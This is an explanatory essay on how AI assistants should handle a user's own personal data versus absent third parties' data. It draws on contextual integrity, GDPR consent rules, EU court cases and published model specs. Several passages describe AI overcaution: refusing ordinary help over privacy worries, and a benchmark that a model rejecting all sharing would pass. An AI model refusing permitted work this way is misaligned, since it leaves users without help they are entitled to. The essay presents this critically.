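# Should an AI assistant treat a user's own personal data differently from other people's?

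## What contextual integrity and consent mean for an assistant

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers a user's questions and carries out tasks for them. Many assistants now keep notes from earlier conversations, search the user's mailbox, open files and send messages. This gives them access to personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. Users share a lot of data about themselves, but they also talk about relatives, colleagues and former partners who are not present, and their mailboxes contain facts about people they have never mentioned. Anyone who trains an assistant or writes rules for one has to decide whether it should treat the user's own data differently from other people's.

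Consent and contextual integrity help to frame that decision. Most people know consent from cookie banners and hospital forms. Contextual integrity is the theory that a transfer of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its social context. Helen Nissenbaum introduced the theory in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) as part of an argument against public surveillance, and researchers have since applied it to language models.

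### Privacy as appropriate flow

Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that whether a disclosure violates privacy depends on the norms, often unwritten, of a particular social context such as health care, work or family life. She rejects the common view that privacy is secrecy and every disclosure is a loss. A tenant who shows a landlord proof of income gives up no privacy, nor does a taxpayer who reports earnings to the government, because renting and taxation depend on those disclosures. A friend who repeats the details of someone's troubled marriage does violate privacy, even where no law forbids it. Each context has its own roles (nurse, patient, tenant), usual activities and purposes, such as curing disease. Nissenbaum regards the purposes as the most important part.

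To compare a flow of information with a norm, one has to describe both in the same terms. Nissenbaum uses five parameters:

- the sender, who passes the information on
- the recipient, who gets it
- the data subject, whom the information is about
- the type of information, such as a diagnosis, a grade or a salary
- the transmission principle, which is the condition under which the information passes

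The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Nissenbaum (2015), in *Respecting Context to Protect Privacy*, likens it to a sluicegate. When a mortgage applicant signs a waiver, the gate opens and a credit bureau sends the bank the applicant's credit report. Other transmission principles include "in confidence", "as required by law" and "sold".

A visit to the doctor is a good test case, which Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) also use in *Position*. A patient tells a doctor, in confidence, about his own chest pains. He is both the sender and the data subject, and nobody would object to this flow of information, though a small change would be enough for somebody to object.

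If what a patient tells a doctor goes to the patient's employer or an advertiser, the flow is inappropriate because the recipient is different, even though the information is no more sensitive than before. The type of information can also make a flow inappropriate, even when the recipient is the doctor. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, notes that a medical context makes it appropriate to share one's physical condition, but not one's salary.

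If an employer, rather than the patient, calls the surgery to report the patient's chest pains, the doctor learns the same thing. But the patient can fairly ask how the employer found out and why the employer thought it right to call.

The data subject is a harder case, because changing it may or may not break a norm, depending on who is telling whom, what they are telling and on what terms. If the patient describes a named neighbour's chest pains, the doctor has no use for the information and the neighbour has grounds for complaint. But if the patient says that his father had a heart attack at fifty, he is giving the family history that doctors routinely ask for, even though his father has probably never agreed to this.

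The remaining element is the transmission principle, which here is confidentiality. Nissenbaum (2007), in *Privacy in Context*, explains that confidentiality prohibits the recipient from sharing the information with others later. If the surgery were free to sell what patients disclose, the same conversation in the same room would become a breach. Reciprocity would also be out of place, because patients, unlike friends who tell each other about their ailments, do not expect to hear about the doctor's. Confidentiality matters beyond sparing patients embarrassment, because those who fear exposure may lie to their physicians or stay away, which endangers other people when the disease is infectious.

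Since any parameter can change the judgement, a description that omits one is not much use. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu call the outcome inconclusive, and Nissenbaum cites two large survey experiments, run with Kirsten Martin, which indicated that people interpret incomplete descriptions differently. A list of "sensitive" data types alone is therefore a poor rule for an assistant.

Some researchers have turned the parameters into a formal test. *Context Reasoner* (2025), which trains language models to judge compliance, treats a flow $F$ as a set of transfers $t$, each with its own subject, sender, recipient and information type. With $P$ as the context's set of transmission principles, the flow complies when

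$$\forall t \in F\ \ \exists p \in P:\ p(t) = \text{true}.$$

Under this rule, every transfer must satisfy at least one transmission principle. This is rather permissive, because a transfer that satisfies one principle passes even if it fails all the others. A rule that included flat prohibitions, such as "never to the employer", would need a second clause.

Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged adding a sixth parameter to the five, for how the recipient uses the information, and by 2019 Nissenbaum was increasingly persuaded. Use matters for assistants because people usually tell an assistant something to get a particular thing done. Five parameters can be enough if the transmission principle includes the purpose. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do roughly this when they give "for a medical check up" as the transmission principle in their version of the doctor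 example.

Nissenbaum presumes that breaking an established norm is wrong, then weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the context. She can therefore defend giving patients' details to public health officials to contain an outbreak, even against a patient's wishes. Assistants will need this weighing fairly often, since many of the information flows they create are relatively new. They also move between contexts. The designer of a hospital system can usually assume that the data subject is a patient, but an assistant may handle a recipe, a tax return and a family quarrel in one afternoon.

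A single request can also involve more than one flow of information. Information passes from the user or a file to the assistant, and then perhaps to an outside recipient (anyone other than the user, including a website or another program). In an example from Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI*, an assistant that makes a doctor's appointment for someone should pass on who the patient is and any medical history that matters, but leave out insurance details that the clinic doesn't need. Sending those details would be wrong even if it was appropriate for the assistant to have them.

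*Can LLMs keep a secret?* (Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a hypothetical case in which Alice tells a meeting that Kate has serious health concerns and adds that this stays between them. Kate then joins, and an assistant has to write a summary for everyone who attended. Kate already knows about her own health, but the summary could reveal to her that Alice has been discussing it. Even sharing information with the person it describes can therefore break a confidence.

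### What counts as consent

Consent is an important transmission principle, but it is one of many. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, gives a widely used definition of consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the data subject's wishes, made through a statement or a clear affirmative action. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (European Data Protection Board, 2020) explains what the four adjectives require.

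Consent is free only if the person can refuse, or withdraw later, without suffering for it. In the Board's view, employees can seldom consent freely to an employer's request because they have reason to fear the consequences of refusing. To give informed consent, people must know at least who will use their data, which data will be used, for what purpose, and that they can withdraw consent later. Silence, a pre-ticked box, and merely continuing to use a service do not count as unambiguous signs of consent.

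Consent must be specific, so it applies only to the purpose for which it was given. The Board's example is a cable television network that collects viewing habits, with its subscribers' consent, to recommend films. If the network later wants to let other companies target advertising at those subscribers, it needs to ask them again. The same reasoning applies to an assistant. A user who says she has coeliac disease and asks for dinner ideas has plainly agreed, in the everyday sense, to the assistant using that fact to suggest meals, but not to the assistant mentioning it in an email to her landlord.

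Normally only the person the data is about can consent. Nissenbaum notes that a norm may instead call for the consent of a parent or legal guardian, so a user asking about her own small child may be able to consent for the child. A user generally cannot consent for a brother, a friend or an employee.

An absent person, meaning a data subject who is neither the user nor present in the conversation, cannot consent in a chat because she does not know it is taking place. Nobody has told her what the assistant is, what the user wants from it or who will read the result, and she has had no chance to refuse. The user can report that she agreed ("my sister says you can look at her scans"). The report may well be true, but it is only evidence of consent she gave elsewhere, perhaps for a narrower purpose, and the assistant can rarely check it.

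That does not require an assistant to refuse to discuss her. It was appropriate for the doctor to learn of the father's heart attack without the father's consent. Data protection law also recognises grounds other than consent for using personal data, and critics of consent doubt that it should be so central.

### When one person's choice exposes another

Much personal data concerns several people at once. One person's privacy can therefore depend on what others choose to share, which is called interdependent privacy. In *Interdependent Privacy (IDP)*, Humbert and Huguenin credit Biczók and Chia with coining the term in 2013 and trace the problem to a few causes. The data may directly feature more than one person. It may be about one person but allow inferences about another, as when a genetic test reveals something about the test-taker's siblings. Or someone may pass on what another person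 entrusted to them.

A group photo is a clear example of data about several people. When one person uploads it, they disclose where everyone in the picture was and with whom. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the primary data subject, whom the data mainly concerns, from secondary data subjects, who also appear in the data but may not know about the sharing or have agreed to it. The paper applies this distinction to assistants that take notes in meetings, where one participant starts the recording and the others are recorded too.

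A contact list exposes people who may never have met one another. Salehzadeh Niksirat, Velykoivanenko and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Address Books' (Interdependent) Privacy Issues*, surveyed users of online address books and found that a large majority had let at least one outside app read their contacts. Each such permission can hand over names, telephone numbers and sometimes birthdays, often without the listed people's knowledge. Two of the researchers also opened accounts with five email providers, entered each other's details in their address books, and then asked the providers for the data about themselves. No provider supplied the entry from the other researcher's address book, and Proton replied that retrieving it was technically too complex. The test was small, but it suggests that people on a contact list may be unable to control the sharing of their details or find out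 about it afterwards.

### Whose data it is, and how it arrived

The phrase "the user's data" can mean data about the user or data that the user supplied. Discussions of privacy in assistants often switch between these meanings, which causes confusion when data fits only one of them. It helps to ask separately whom the data is about and how it reached the assistant.

| Data subject | Typed by the user | Remembered from an earlier conversation | Found by a tool |
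|---|---|---|---|
| The user | The user's asthma, in a request for a training plan | The asthma, when the user later plans a holiday | A clinic's letter in the user's mailbox |
| An absent person | A friend's divorce, in a request for advice on what to say | The divorce, when the user later drafts party invitations | A job applicant's home address in a shared file |

Self-disclosed data, meaning personal data that users give the assistant about themselves, falls only in the first two cells of the upper row. The clinic's letter is also about the user, but the clinic wrote it, and the user may have forgotten it is there. The information about the friend's divorce came from the user but is about the friend.

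The columns matter because they affect how much the assistant knows about where a piece of information came from and on what conditions it was shared. When the user has just typed something, the request beside it usually makes the purpose clear. A remembered fact may be stored without its purpose, so a note reading "has asthma" no longer shows that the user mentioned it for a training plan. A tool result is whatever the assistant obtains by searching, opening a file or calling another program. Its original sender is often someone other than the user, and that sender may have set conditions that don't appear in the conversation. For example, the owner of a mailbox can permit the assistant to search it, but the people who wrote the messages in it have not given permission.

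Knowing which cell of the grid a case falls in isn't enough to decide it, because the grid leaves out the recipient and the type of information. Reminding users of their own asthma in a private chat is very different from mentioning it to their insurer. Some data also belongs in both rows, such as a group photo that includes the user.

### Ana's message

Ana manages a small team and asks her assistant to write to them that she will be away on Thursday and Friday, that somebody needs to take over her share of a budget, and that she wants to arrange a full day of planning for the following week. She mentions to the assistant that she is taking the two days to help her brother, who has fallen badly into debt. A month ago, while asking for a meal plan, she told it that she has diabetes, and it kept a note. With her permission, the assistant searches her mailbox to find out who has already worked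 on the budget. One result is an email from the finance department that gives the salary of Daniel, a colleague who will receive Ana's message.

Ana disclosed her own diabetes. It is somewhat relevant to the planning day because she needs to eat at regular times. The assistant could propose a fixed lunch break, with or without giving the reason, or wait for her to raise the subject.

The debts are Ana's brother's, and he has not agreed to her telling anyone about them, let alone her whole team. Ana brought them up herself, and they would explain her absence more fully than "family reasons" does. She may have wanted the assistant to include them in the message, or she may only have been explaining herself to it.

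The assistant found Daniel's salary in a message in Ana's mailbox while searching for something else. Ana did not ask for it, and Daniel does not know that the assistant has read it. But Ana could open the message herself, and she might later ask the assistant what he earns.

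## Does it matter whose data it is?

Ana's message to her team could reveal her own diabetes, her brother's debts or Daniel's salary. Most people would probably say that she may announce the diabetes if she likes, while the debts and the salary aren't hers to announce. There are at least four views of what an assistant should make of that difference:

- Users can waive their own privacy but nobody else's, so absent people need more protection.
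- The data subject is only one of the five parameters of an information flow, so no general ranking of people holds.
- People are entitled to talk about the others in their lives, so an assistant should treat the data a user supplies alike, whoever it concerns.
- Self-disclosed data sometimes needs more care than other people's, because users overshare and the assistant accumulates what they tell it.

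### What users can waive

The case for protecting absent people more strongly starts with the effect of consent. In *Murky Consent*, Solove (2024) borrows the phrase "moral magic" from the philosopher Heidi Hurd, who observed that consent can turn a trespass into a dinner party. If Ana tells the assistant to mention her diabetes to the team, the disclosure is acceptable because she chose it, but she can't consent on her brother's behalf to sharing facts about him.

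Ana will also read the draft and probably catch a mistake about herself, but nobody in the conversation has much reason to look for one about her brother. A small number of people can also consent on behalf of very many others. According to *Your Data Is My Data* (Kamleitner and Mitchell, 2019), only 270,000 people installed Cambridge Analytica's Facebook personality quiz, but the company obtained data on more than 71 million people through it, an average of 263 others for each person who took the quiz.

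One problem with this argument is that consent may be nearly as weak when users give it for themselves. In the United States, organisations usually post a privacy notice and treat people as consenting if they keep using the service or don't opt out. Solove doesn't regard this as evidence of consent, since hardly anyone reads the notices. He thinks the European approach, which requires people to opt in, is better but still fails. Even experts can't fully understand what algorithms will do with the data, and people tire of requests from thousands of organisations and stop considering each one. Shorter notices don't solve the problem because they leave out the details that matter.

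Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, add that one person's consent can make another's refusal pointless. The American retailer Target identified the shopping habits that distinguished customers on its baby shower registry. It then searched for the same habits in the records of other customers, who had not told it about a pregnancy, to work out who was likely to be pregnant. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority" and point out that withholding consent achieves less as the people who consent become more representative of the population.

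Both critiques target organisations that collect data for broad or unpredictable purposes, and Solove limits his to everyday dealings such as using apps and buying products. Someone who types "I have asthma, write me a running plan" is in a better position, because she has chosen one fact and one use for it and will see the result within seconds. She knows much less about what will happen to that sentence if the company behind the assistant stores it, trains on it or uses it to choose advertisements. Her waiver is therefore fairly good for the running plan but poor for most other purposes.

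Barocas and Nissenbaum also want to keep consent. They compare it with medicine, where a patient facing an unusually risky treatment signs a form only after expert reviewers have judged that the likely benefit justifies the risk, so the signature is one safeguard among several. By the same reasoning, a user's agreement should not alone determine what an assistant may do with personal data.

The waiver argument still shows that Ana can permit an unusual disclosure about herself but not one about her brother. It doesn't show that every disclosure about him needs permission.

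### Changing one thing at a time

We can test how much it matters whose data it is by changing only the person the data is about in a request, then changing only the recipient.

| What changes | One request | The other request | Does the right answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject | I have bipolar disorder. What should I know about lithium? | My sister has bipolar disorder. What should I know about lithium? | No. Both users need much the same information. |
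| Data subject | Write a public post saying that I have HIV. | Write a public post saying that my former partner has HIV. | Yes. Only the former partner can make that choice. |
| Data subject | Here is my location history. Where do I go on Tuesday evenings? | Here is my wife's location history. Where does she go on Tuesday evenings? | Yes. The user may be spying on her. |
| Recipient | Fill in this form for my doctor from what you know about me. | Fill in this form for my landlord from what you know about me. | Yes. The user's health history belongs only in the doctor's form. |
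| Recipient | Tell my brother's debt adviser what he owes. | Tell my team what he owes. | Yes. The adviser needs the figure and the team doesn't. |
| Recipient | Tell my sister that I passed my driving test. | Tell my colleagues that I passed my driving test. | No. Hardly anyone would mind either. |

I could have chosen other pairs, so counting the rows proves nothing.

Whose data it is makes little difference when the user only wants to understand something or cope with it. It matters more when the information will reach other people, or when the assistant would be inferring something new about a person who isn't there. Who receives the information can also change how the assistant should respond, whether the data is about the user or someone else.

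A general ranking would need more than this. It would have to hold that whenever a fact about an absent person may flow, the same fact about the user may flow too. Let $c$ stand for the sender, recipient, type of information and transmission principle, and let $A(s, c)$ mean that a flow about subject $s$ is appropriate. The ranking then claims that

$$A(\text{absent person}, c) \Rightarrow A(\text{user}, c) \quad \text{for every } c.$$

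A school's medical form is a counterexample. When a parent asks the assistant to complete it, the child's nut allergy belongs on the form and the parent's own allergy doesn't, although everything in $c$ is the same. Similarly, an employer expects a job reference to describe the applicant's weaknesses, not the referee's.

A defender of the ranking could reply that the parent may add her own allergy if she wants to, and nobody is wronged. That is true, and users are special because they can authorise departures from a norm when only their own interests are at stake. Without such an instruction, the assistant has to follow the norm, which sometimes favours sharing the absent person's data over the user's.

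There is also a practical objection to judging each flow by its context. People disagree about norms, and "be careful with other people's data" is much easier to teach and check than a judgement with five inputs. That rule seems a reasonable default when the assistant is about to send something to an outside recipient and can't tell what the norm is, because the person the data is about has no chance to stop it. When the assistant is giving private advice, the rule would mostly get in the way.

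### Talking about the people in one's life

Sandra Petronio's communication privacy management theory offers some support for treating everything a user supplies alike. Petronio and Reierson (2009) set out its six principles in *Regulating the Privacy of Confidentiality*. People believe they own their private information and therefore have a right to control it. They control it through their own rules. When they tell somebody, that person becomes a co-owner. Ideally, the co-owners then agree on who else may know and how much. Often they don't, and the result is "boundary turbulence", a breakdown in how they manage the information together.

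*Communication Privacy Management Theory*, by Petronio, Child and Hall, gives the example of Jamie, who has gonorrhoea and believes it came from Quinn, a sexual partner. Quinn tells other people about their conversation, and Jamie soon reads mocking posts on Twitter. When challenged, Quinn answers that it is Quinn's health too.

Quinn has a point, because Jamie's diagnosis is also information about Quinn's own risk of infection. If Quinn had asked an assistant whether to get tested and how to tell other partners, refusing to help for the sake of Jamie's privacy would have been absurd, and possibly dangerous to those partners. The same goes for much else that people need advice about, including bereavement, divorce and bullying at work, because they can't describe these parts of their lives without describing other people.

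But co-ownership is also a reason not to treat all the data a user supplies alike. Petronio and Reierson explain that the original owner does not expect to lose control of the information, and sees the confidant as having "fiduciary" responsibilities, like someone who manages another person's money. Quinn may have a right to discuss the infection with a doctor and still wrong Jamie by telling friends. Confidants often break this trust. In one study that Petronio and Reierson describe, parents reported that relatives were the most likely to pass on a child's medical condition without permission. A user's knowledge of something is therefore weak evidence that the user has permission to share it.

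An assistant usually can't tell what a confidant promised, and a promise of secrecy doesn't always settle whether the confidant should share the information. Petronio and colleagues imagine a variation on the story in which Quinn confides suicidal feelings to friends and asks them to tell nobody, but one friend tells others out of concern for Quinn's safety. An assistant that enforced every promise would hinder that friend.

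The theory also can't justify rules by itself, because it describes what people believe they own and how they behave. It can predict when Jamie will feel betrayed, but showing that Jamie is right requires a further moral argument.

Kamleitner and Mitchell look at the same problem from the side of the person who shares. Their example is Jane, who installs a weather app and lets it read her contacts. If a stranger in the street asked for her mother's contact details, Jane would probably refuse, yet she gives them to the app without a thought. Kamleitner and Mitchell argue that protecting others takes three steps, each of which depends on the one before:

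1. Realise that a transfer is taking place. Data leaves a phone without any visible sign.
2. Recognise that other people have rights in the data. An app that asks for "your contacts" makes this easy to miss.
3. Respect those rights, by not sharing, by asking the people concerned, or by altering the data so that it no longer identifies them.

The steps come from comparing cases gathered over a year from internet forums, news reports and conversations. They are therefore a plausible account of how sharing goes wrong, but they don't measure how often it fails at each point.

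An assistant could help with all three. Ana may not have realised that searching her mailbox would turn up Daniel's salary. Before she sends her message, the assistant could point out that the draft mentions her brother's debts and suggest "family reasons" instead.

Current evidence suggests that models are better at recognising that data belongs to several people than at judging whether sharing it is appropriate. Hussain and colleagues tested eight open models. Six scored above 90% on the first task, but five scored below 77% on the second. Even a high score on the second task would not show that a model can tell acceptable sharing from unacceptable sharing, because every scenario described a violation and a model that disapproved of all sharing would have scored perfectly.

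### When users' own data needs more care

Even if users may waive their own privacy, an assistant still has reason to be careful with what they say about themselves, because it is likely to learn more about the user than about anyone else. A user might mention a brother twice in a year, but over the same year mention their own poor sleep in January, a quarrel with a manager in March and a new prescription in May. None of these details reveals much alone, but an employer or insurer could learn a good deal from them together.

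Solove (2013) argues in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* that people should assess the costs and benefits of privacy cumulatively. This is hard for users who decide what to type one message at a time. Under its *Europe privacy policy* (2026), OpenAI may remember details across conversations when a user has memory switched on and use them to suggest new topics.

Regulators have started to look at chatbot privacy. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the draft guidelines cover chatbot memory and that the Council planned to adopt them in November. In October, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony drew attention to the privacy risks of personalised advertising in chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026).

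The obvious objection is that adults can decide for themselves what to reveal. Solove wrote in 2013 that paternalistic measures deny people's freedom to choose even more directly than bad consent does, and in 2024 that some people gladly trade their data for discounts or free services. A user who mentions an eating disorder while asking for recipes has reason to be annoyed by a warning about oversharing. The warning also comes too late, because she has already sent the message.

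However, extra care can apply to how data is used after the user discloses it. Where consent is doubtful, Solove would give organisations only a weak licence to use the data, along with four duties: to obtain consent appropriately, to avoid thwarting reasonable expectations, to be loyal and to avoid unreasonable risk. Ana would expect the note about her diabetes to affect later recipes, but could reasonably be surprised to find it in a message to her team. The assistant can respect that expectation without asking her why she mentioned the diabetes.

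### Where EU law draws the line

Under what lawyers call the household exemption, the European Union's GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) doesn't apply when an individual handles personal data in a "purely personal or household activity". According to *Recital 18 Not Applicable to Personal or Household Activities*, an explanatory passage of the regulation reproduced on gdpr-info.eu, such activities could include correspondence, keeping addresses and social networking, if they have no connection to professional or commercial activity.

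Two cases at the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) show how far the exemption goes. Bodil Lindqvist, who helped prepare people for Communion in a Swedish parish, set up web pages at home in 1998. The pages described 18 of her colleagues in mildly humorous terms, gave some of their telephone numbers, and mentioned that one had injured her foot and was working part-time on medical grounds. She was fined 4,000 kronor (about €450) and appealed.

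According to the press release on the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-101/01* (2003), the Court held that the foot injury was health data and that the pages fell outside the exemption. In a passage quoted by Out-Law News, the judges said the exemption did not apply because publication on the internet had made the data accessible to "an indefinite number of people".

The other case is the CJEU's *František Ryneš v Úřad pro ochranu osobních údajů* (2014). After several years of attacks on his family and home, Ryneš fixed a camera under his eaves. It recorded his own entrance, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. Somebody then broke a window, and the recording helped identify two suspects. One of them asked the Czech data protection office whether the camera was lawful. The office found that Ryneš had filmed passers-by without their consent and without informing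 them.

The Court read the exemption narrowly, stressing the word "purely", and held that it didn't cover a camera pointed at a public space. The filming could still be legal, because the law could take account of his interest in protecting his family and property. The Court also said that writing letters and keeping an address book remain household activities even if they "incidentally concern" other people's private lives.

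The exemption therefore depends much more on the setting and the audience than on whose data it is. A letter to a friend about a sister's illness is exempt, but posting the same details on a public web page is not. This is close to the view that people may talk about others in their lives, but with a limit when the recipient changes.

Both judgments interpret the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced. *I tweet therefore I am subject to data protection law* (Van Alsenoy, 2016) reports that lawmakers kept the wording of the exemption but substantially changed the explanatory recital, which now mentions social networking. The older cases are still relevant, though the new recital leaves some room to argue about them.

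The household exemption seems to cover much of what people do with chatbots. IAPP's *Data subjects as controllers* says that an individual can be the "controller" of the personal data in a prompt and its output, meaning the one who decides why and how to process it, but that the exemption will apply in many cases. The European Data Protection Board reasons similarly about smart glasses in a statement republished by Europrivacy. Using the glasses to translate in a private setting is exempt, but posting a video on a public account makes the wearer a controller.

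Ana's message is about work, so the exemption probably doesn't cover it, although her employer, rather than Ana, may be the controller. The European Commission's *What does the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) govern?* confirms that the exemption applies only when there is no professional or commercial connection.

The GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means for household activities (Recital 18). If Quinn asks a chatbot about Jamie's infection, Quinn takes on no duties under the regulation, but the company that runs the chatbot may have duties to Jamie.

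One of these duties depends on where the data came from. Under Article 14 of the European Union's regulation, as adopted in 2016, a controller that obtains personal data from somebody other than the person the data are about must tell that person who it is, what kinds of data it holds, why it holds them, where they came from and what rights the person has. It must do so within a month, or sooner if it contacts the person or discloses the data to another recipient before then.

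Applying this literally to conversations with an assistant would be strange. If Ana told a chatbot about her brother's debts, the company would have to find him and tell him that it had information about his finances and that it came from Ana. This would expose her private conversation to protect his privacy, and the company would need to collect more data about him to reach him.

Article 14 makes exceptions where the person already has the information, where informing them is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and where the law requires secrecy or expressly provides for the disclosure. A provider would presumably rely on disproportionate effort. But the article's examples are archiving, research and statistics, so it isn't clear how far the exception extends to an ordinary chat. Even where it applies, the controller must take appropriate measures to protect the person's rights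 and interests.

Kamleitner and Mitchell point out that the GDPR also doesn't make clear whether Jane or the weather app should get consent from the people in her contact list. Companies can sometimes rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent. EDPB (2026), in guidelines on scraping the web to train generative AI, requires that the interest be legitimate, that the processing be necessary for it, and that the data subject's interests and rights not outweigh it. The last condition gives absent people some protection without requiring their consent.

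More guidance may follow. Ireland's Data Protection Commission said on 4 December that it had been discussing AI agents and related model training with global technology companies (*DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools*, 2026).

### What the user, the provider and the model each owe

A rule about personal data can identify a real duty but assign it to the wrong party. Ana knows whether her brother spoke in confidence, and she can ask him whether he minds her team knowing. The assistant doesn't know and can't ask him. Ana is mainly responsible for keeping his confidence, and she may also have legal duties if she publishes private information about him.

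The provider, the company that runs the assistant, decides what to store, how long to keep it, and whether to train on it or use it for advertising. Some of these decisions affect people who have never used the assistant, however tactful the model's replies are. When a user connects their phone contacts, for example, OpenAI uploads information from the address book, checks which contacts already use its services, and tells the user if others join later.

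An Anthropic policy covers people who are not registered users but whose data may reach the company through training material or web search results. Depending on where they live, they may be able to ask to see their data or have it corrected or deleted. Anthropic warns that correcting a model's output about someone may not always be technically possible. These rights also do little for Ana's brother while he doesn't know that she has mentioned him.

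The model has no legal duties, because a controller must be a person or an organisation. Saying that a model "owes" something is shorthand for how its provider should train it to behave. The model can leave the debts out of Ana's message, decline to work out where somebody's wife goes on Tuesdays, and avoid bringing up a diagnosis in an unrelated task.

An AI model can't make up for a provider's poor handling of data by refusing to discuss it. If Ana mentions her brother's debts, that information is already on the company's servers by the time the model declines to talk about him. Refusing leaves Ana without help and doesn't delete the information. If the worry is storage, the provider should store less or delete sooner. The model's restraint makes a difference when it is about to disclose personal information, infer it or bring it up again.

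## Writing the rule

A developer who wants a model to show restraint at those moments has to describe that restraint before training the model to show it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published such descriptions. OpenAI writes rules with worked examples, while Anthropic now mostly explains its reasons and relies on the model's judgement. Of the clauses discussed below, only an Anthropic principle from 2023 depends mainly on whose data it is.

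### The mayor's phone number and the alumni directory

The 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec told the assistant to refuse requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information was available online (OpenAI, 2025). What counted as private depended partly on context. If a user asked how to reach the mayor of Toronto, the assistant was to give the office telephone number and email address. If the user then asked for the mayor's personal mobile number, it was to decline and offer to help through official channels.

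OpenAI also used examples to discourage over-refusal. When a user asked for estate agents in Plano, Texas, the assistant was supposed to list them with contact details, and OpenAI marked a refusal on privacy grounds as a violation. Another user wanted to propose a partnership to a company called Acme and asked for every employee's email address, home address, telephone number, Social Security number and credit card details. The assistant was supposed to withhold the private details and suggest a better way to approach the company. OpenAI marked a bare refusal as a violation, along with scraping names from networking sites and testing guessed email addresses until some worked.

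A separate clause let the assistant transform or analyse material the user had supplied. In OpenAI's example, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a table of just the names, class years and phone numbers. The assistant should produce the table, and refusing would be a violation.

OpenAI's rule depended much more on where the data came from than on whom it was about. All three requests involve phone numbers. The alumni, like the mayor and Acme's staff, are not in the conversation, and they have probably not agreed to the table either. But the user already has the alumni directory, whereas the assistant would have to find the mayor's mobile number. The clause covered only material that the user included directly, not restricted material that the assistant would have to fetch from a link or a title. The same directory could therefore get a different answer if the user sent its web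 address instead of the file.

OpenAI reasoned that transforming something the user already has adds very little risk, and that many simpler tools could do the same job. It wanted the assistant to assume that the user had the right to provide the material, because OpenAI's terms of use forbid using its services to violate other people's rights. OpenAI left misuse to measures outside the model, such as monitoring for unusual activity, partly because the model often lacks the context to judge.

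This is convincing for translating a letter or correcting its spelling, but weaker when a new format makes a new use practical. Few people would copy three thousand phone numbers out of a PDF by hand, but a table can go straight into a program that sends bulk text messages. The alumni presumably gave their numbers so that classmates could reach them, and using them to sell insurance would break that transmission principle. Still, the assistant can't tell the purpose from the request, and questioning everyone who has a spreadsheet would annoy many people with legitimate purposes, such as club secretaries.

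Combining files is a harder case. Suppose a user uploads the directory and a set of anonymous survey answers that list each respondent's class year and home town, then asks the assistant to match the two. The user supplied all the data, but she could learn from the result who wrote which answers. The directory example doesn't settle whether the assistant should help, though OpenAI's rule against inferring missing parts of disallowed content might cover this case.

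Both clauses had "root" authority, the highest of five levels, so neither users nor developers building on OpenAI's models could switch them off. The text made no explicit exception for consent, even for a user whose sister had asked him to track down her old address, although the assistant might have decided that the address wasn't private in that context.

Root-level rules could also conflict, and OpenAI told the assistant to default to inaction when they did. For example, a user might say that an online friend has just taken an overdose and ask for the friend's home address. Preventing imminent harm was a root-level duty too. On a literal reading of the instruction, the assistant would not look for the address, but it could still urge the user to call the emergency services, who have better ways of finding people.

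### Four checks before data leaves

The 2025 text dealt with outgoing data in a section on privileged information. This included private content that a user or developer provides through messages, files or connected accounts. Before each tool call involving sensitive data, the assistant was to assess:

1. how sensitive the information is and how it is classified
2. whether the recipient is trustworthy, and whether the tool's response will contain sensitive information
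3. what side effects the tool has
4. whether sharing the information fits the user's intent or the scope of action that the user has agreed to

If the assistant was unsure how sensitive the information was or whether to trust the tool, it had to ask for authorisation or avoid the interaction. When an authorised tool could accept provenance labels, the assistant had to pass on the information's source, sensitivity and handling requirements.

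In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks the assistant to analyse customer feedback with an outside market research service and to post a summary on a public blog. The assistant should find out what kinds of data the feedback contains, remove identifying details, check how the service handles data and show the user the draft before publishing it.

In another example, a user gives her income and Social Security number and asks whether she qualifies for a tax credit. The assistant finds a web page that instantly checks eligibility for anyone who adds both numbers to its URL. Opening that URL would send the numbers to whoever runs the site, so the assistant should look for a more legitimate source.

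The same checks apply to the tax example, which concerns the user's own data, and the feedback example, which concerns other people's. The checks cover two of the five parameters of contextual integrity, the type of information and the recipient, and they use the agreed scope to cover something close to a third, the transmission principle. They leave out the data subject, and they cover the original sender only where provenance labels exist.

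That hardly matters for a dubious tax website, which shouldn't get anyone's number. It matters more for Ana's message to her team. Her colleagues are trustworthy, an email has ordinary side effects, and if she tells the assistant to explain her absence, mentioning her brother's debts arguably fits her intent. The debts could therefore pass all four checks unless the assistant considers them too sensitive to share. A fifth check on whose information it is would make the problem much harder to miss.

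### What changed in October 2026

OpenAI replaced this text on 29 October 2026. Its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following the relevant social and professional norms. Ana's message affects her brother, so this care extends to him.

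The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the chain of command, which determines whose instructions override whose, is fundamentally unchanged. So are the "red-line" principles. In 2025 these included a ban on using the models for mass surveillance and a commitment to safeguard individuals' privacy "in their interactions with AI", a phrase that fits users better than the people they talk about.

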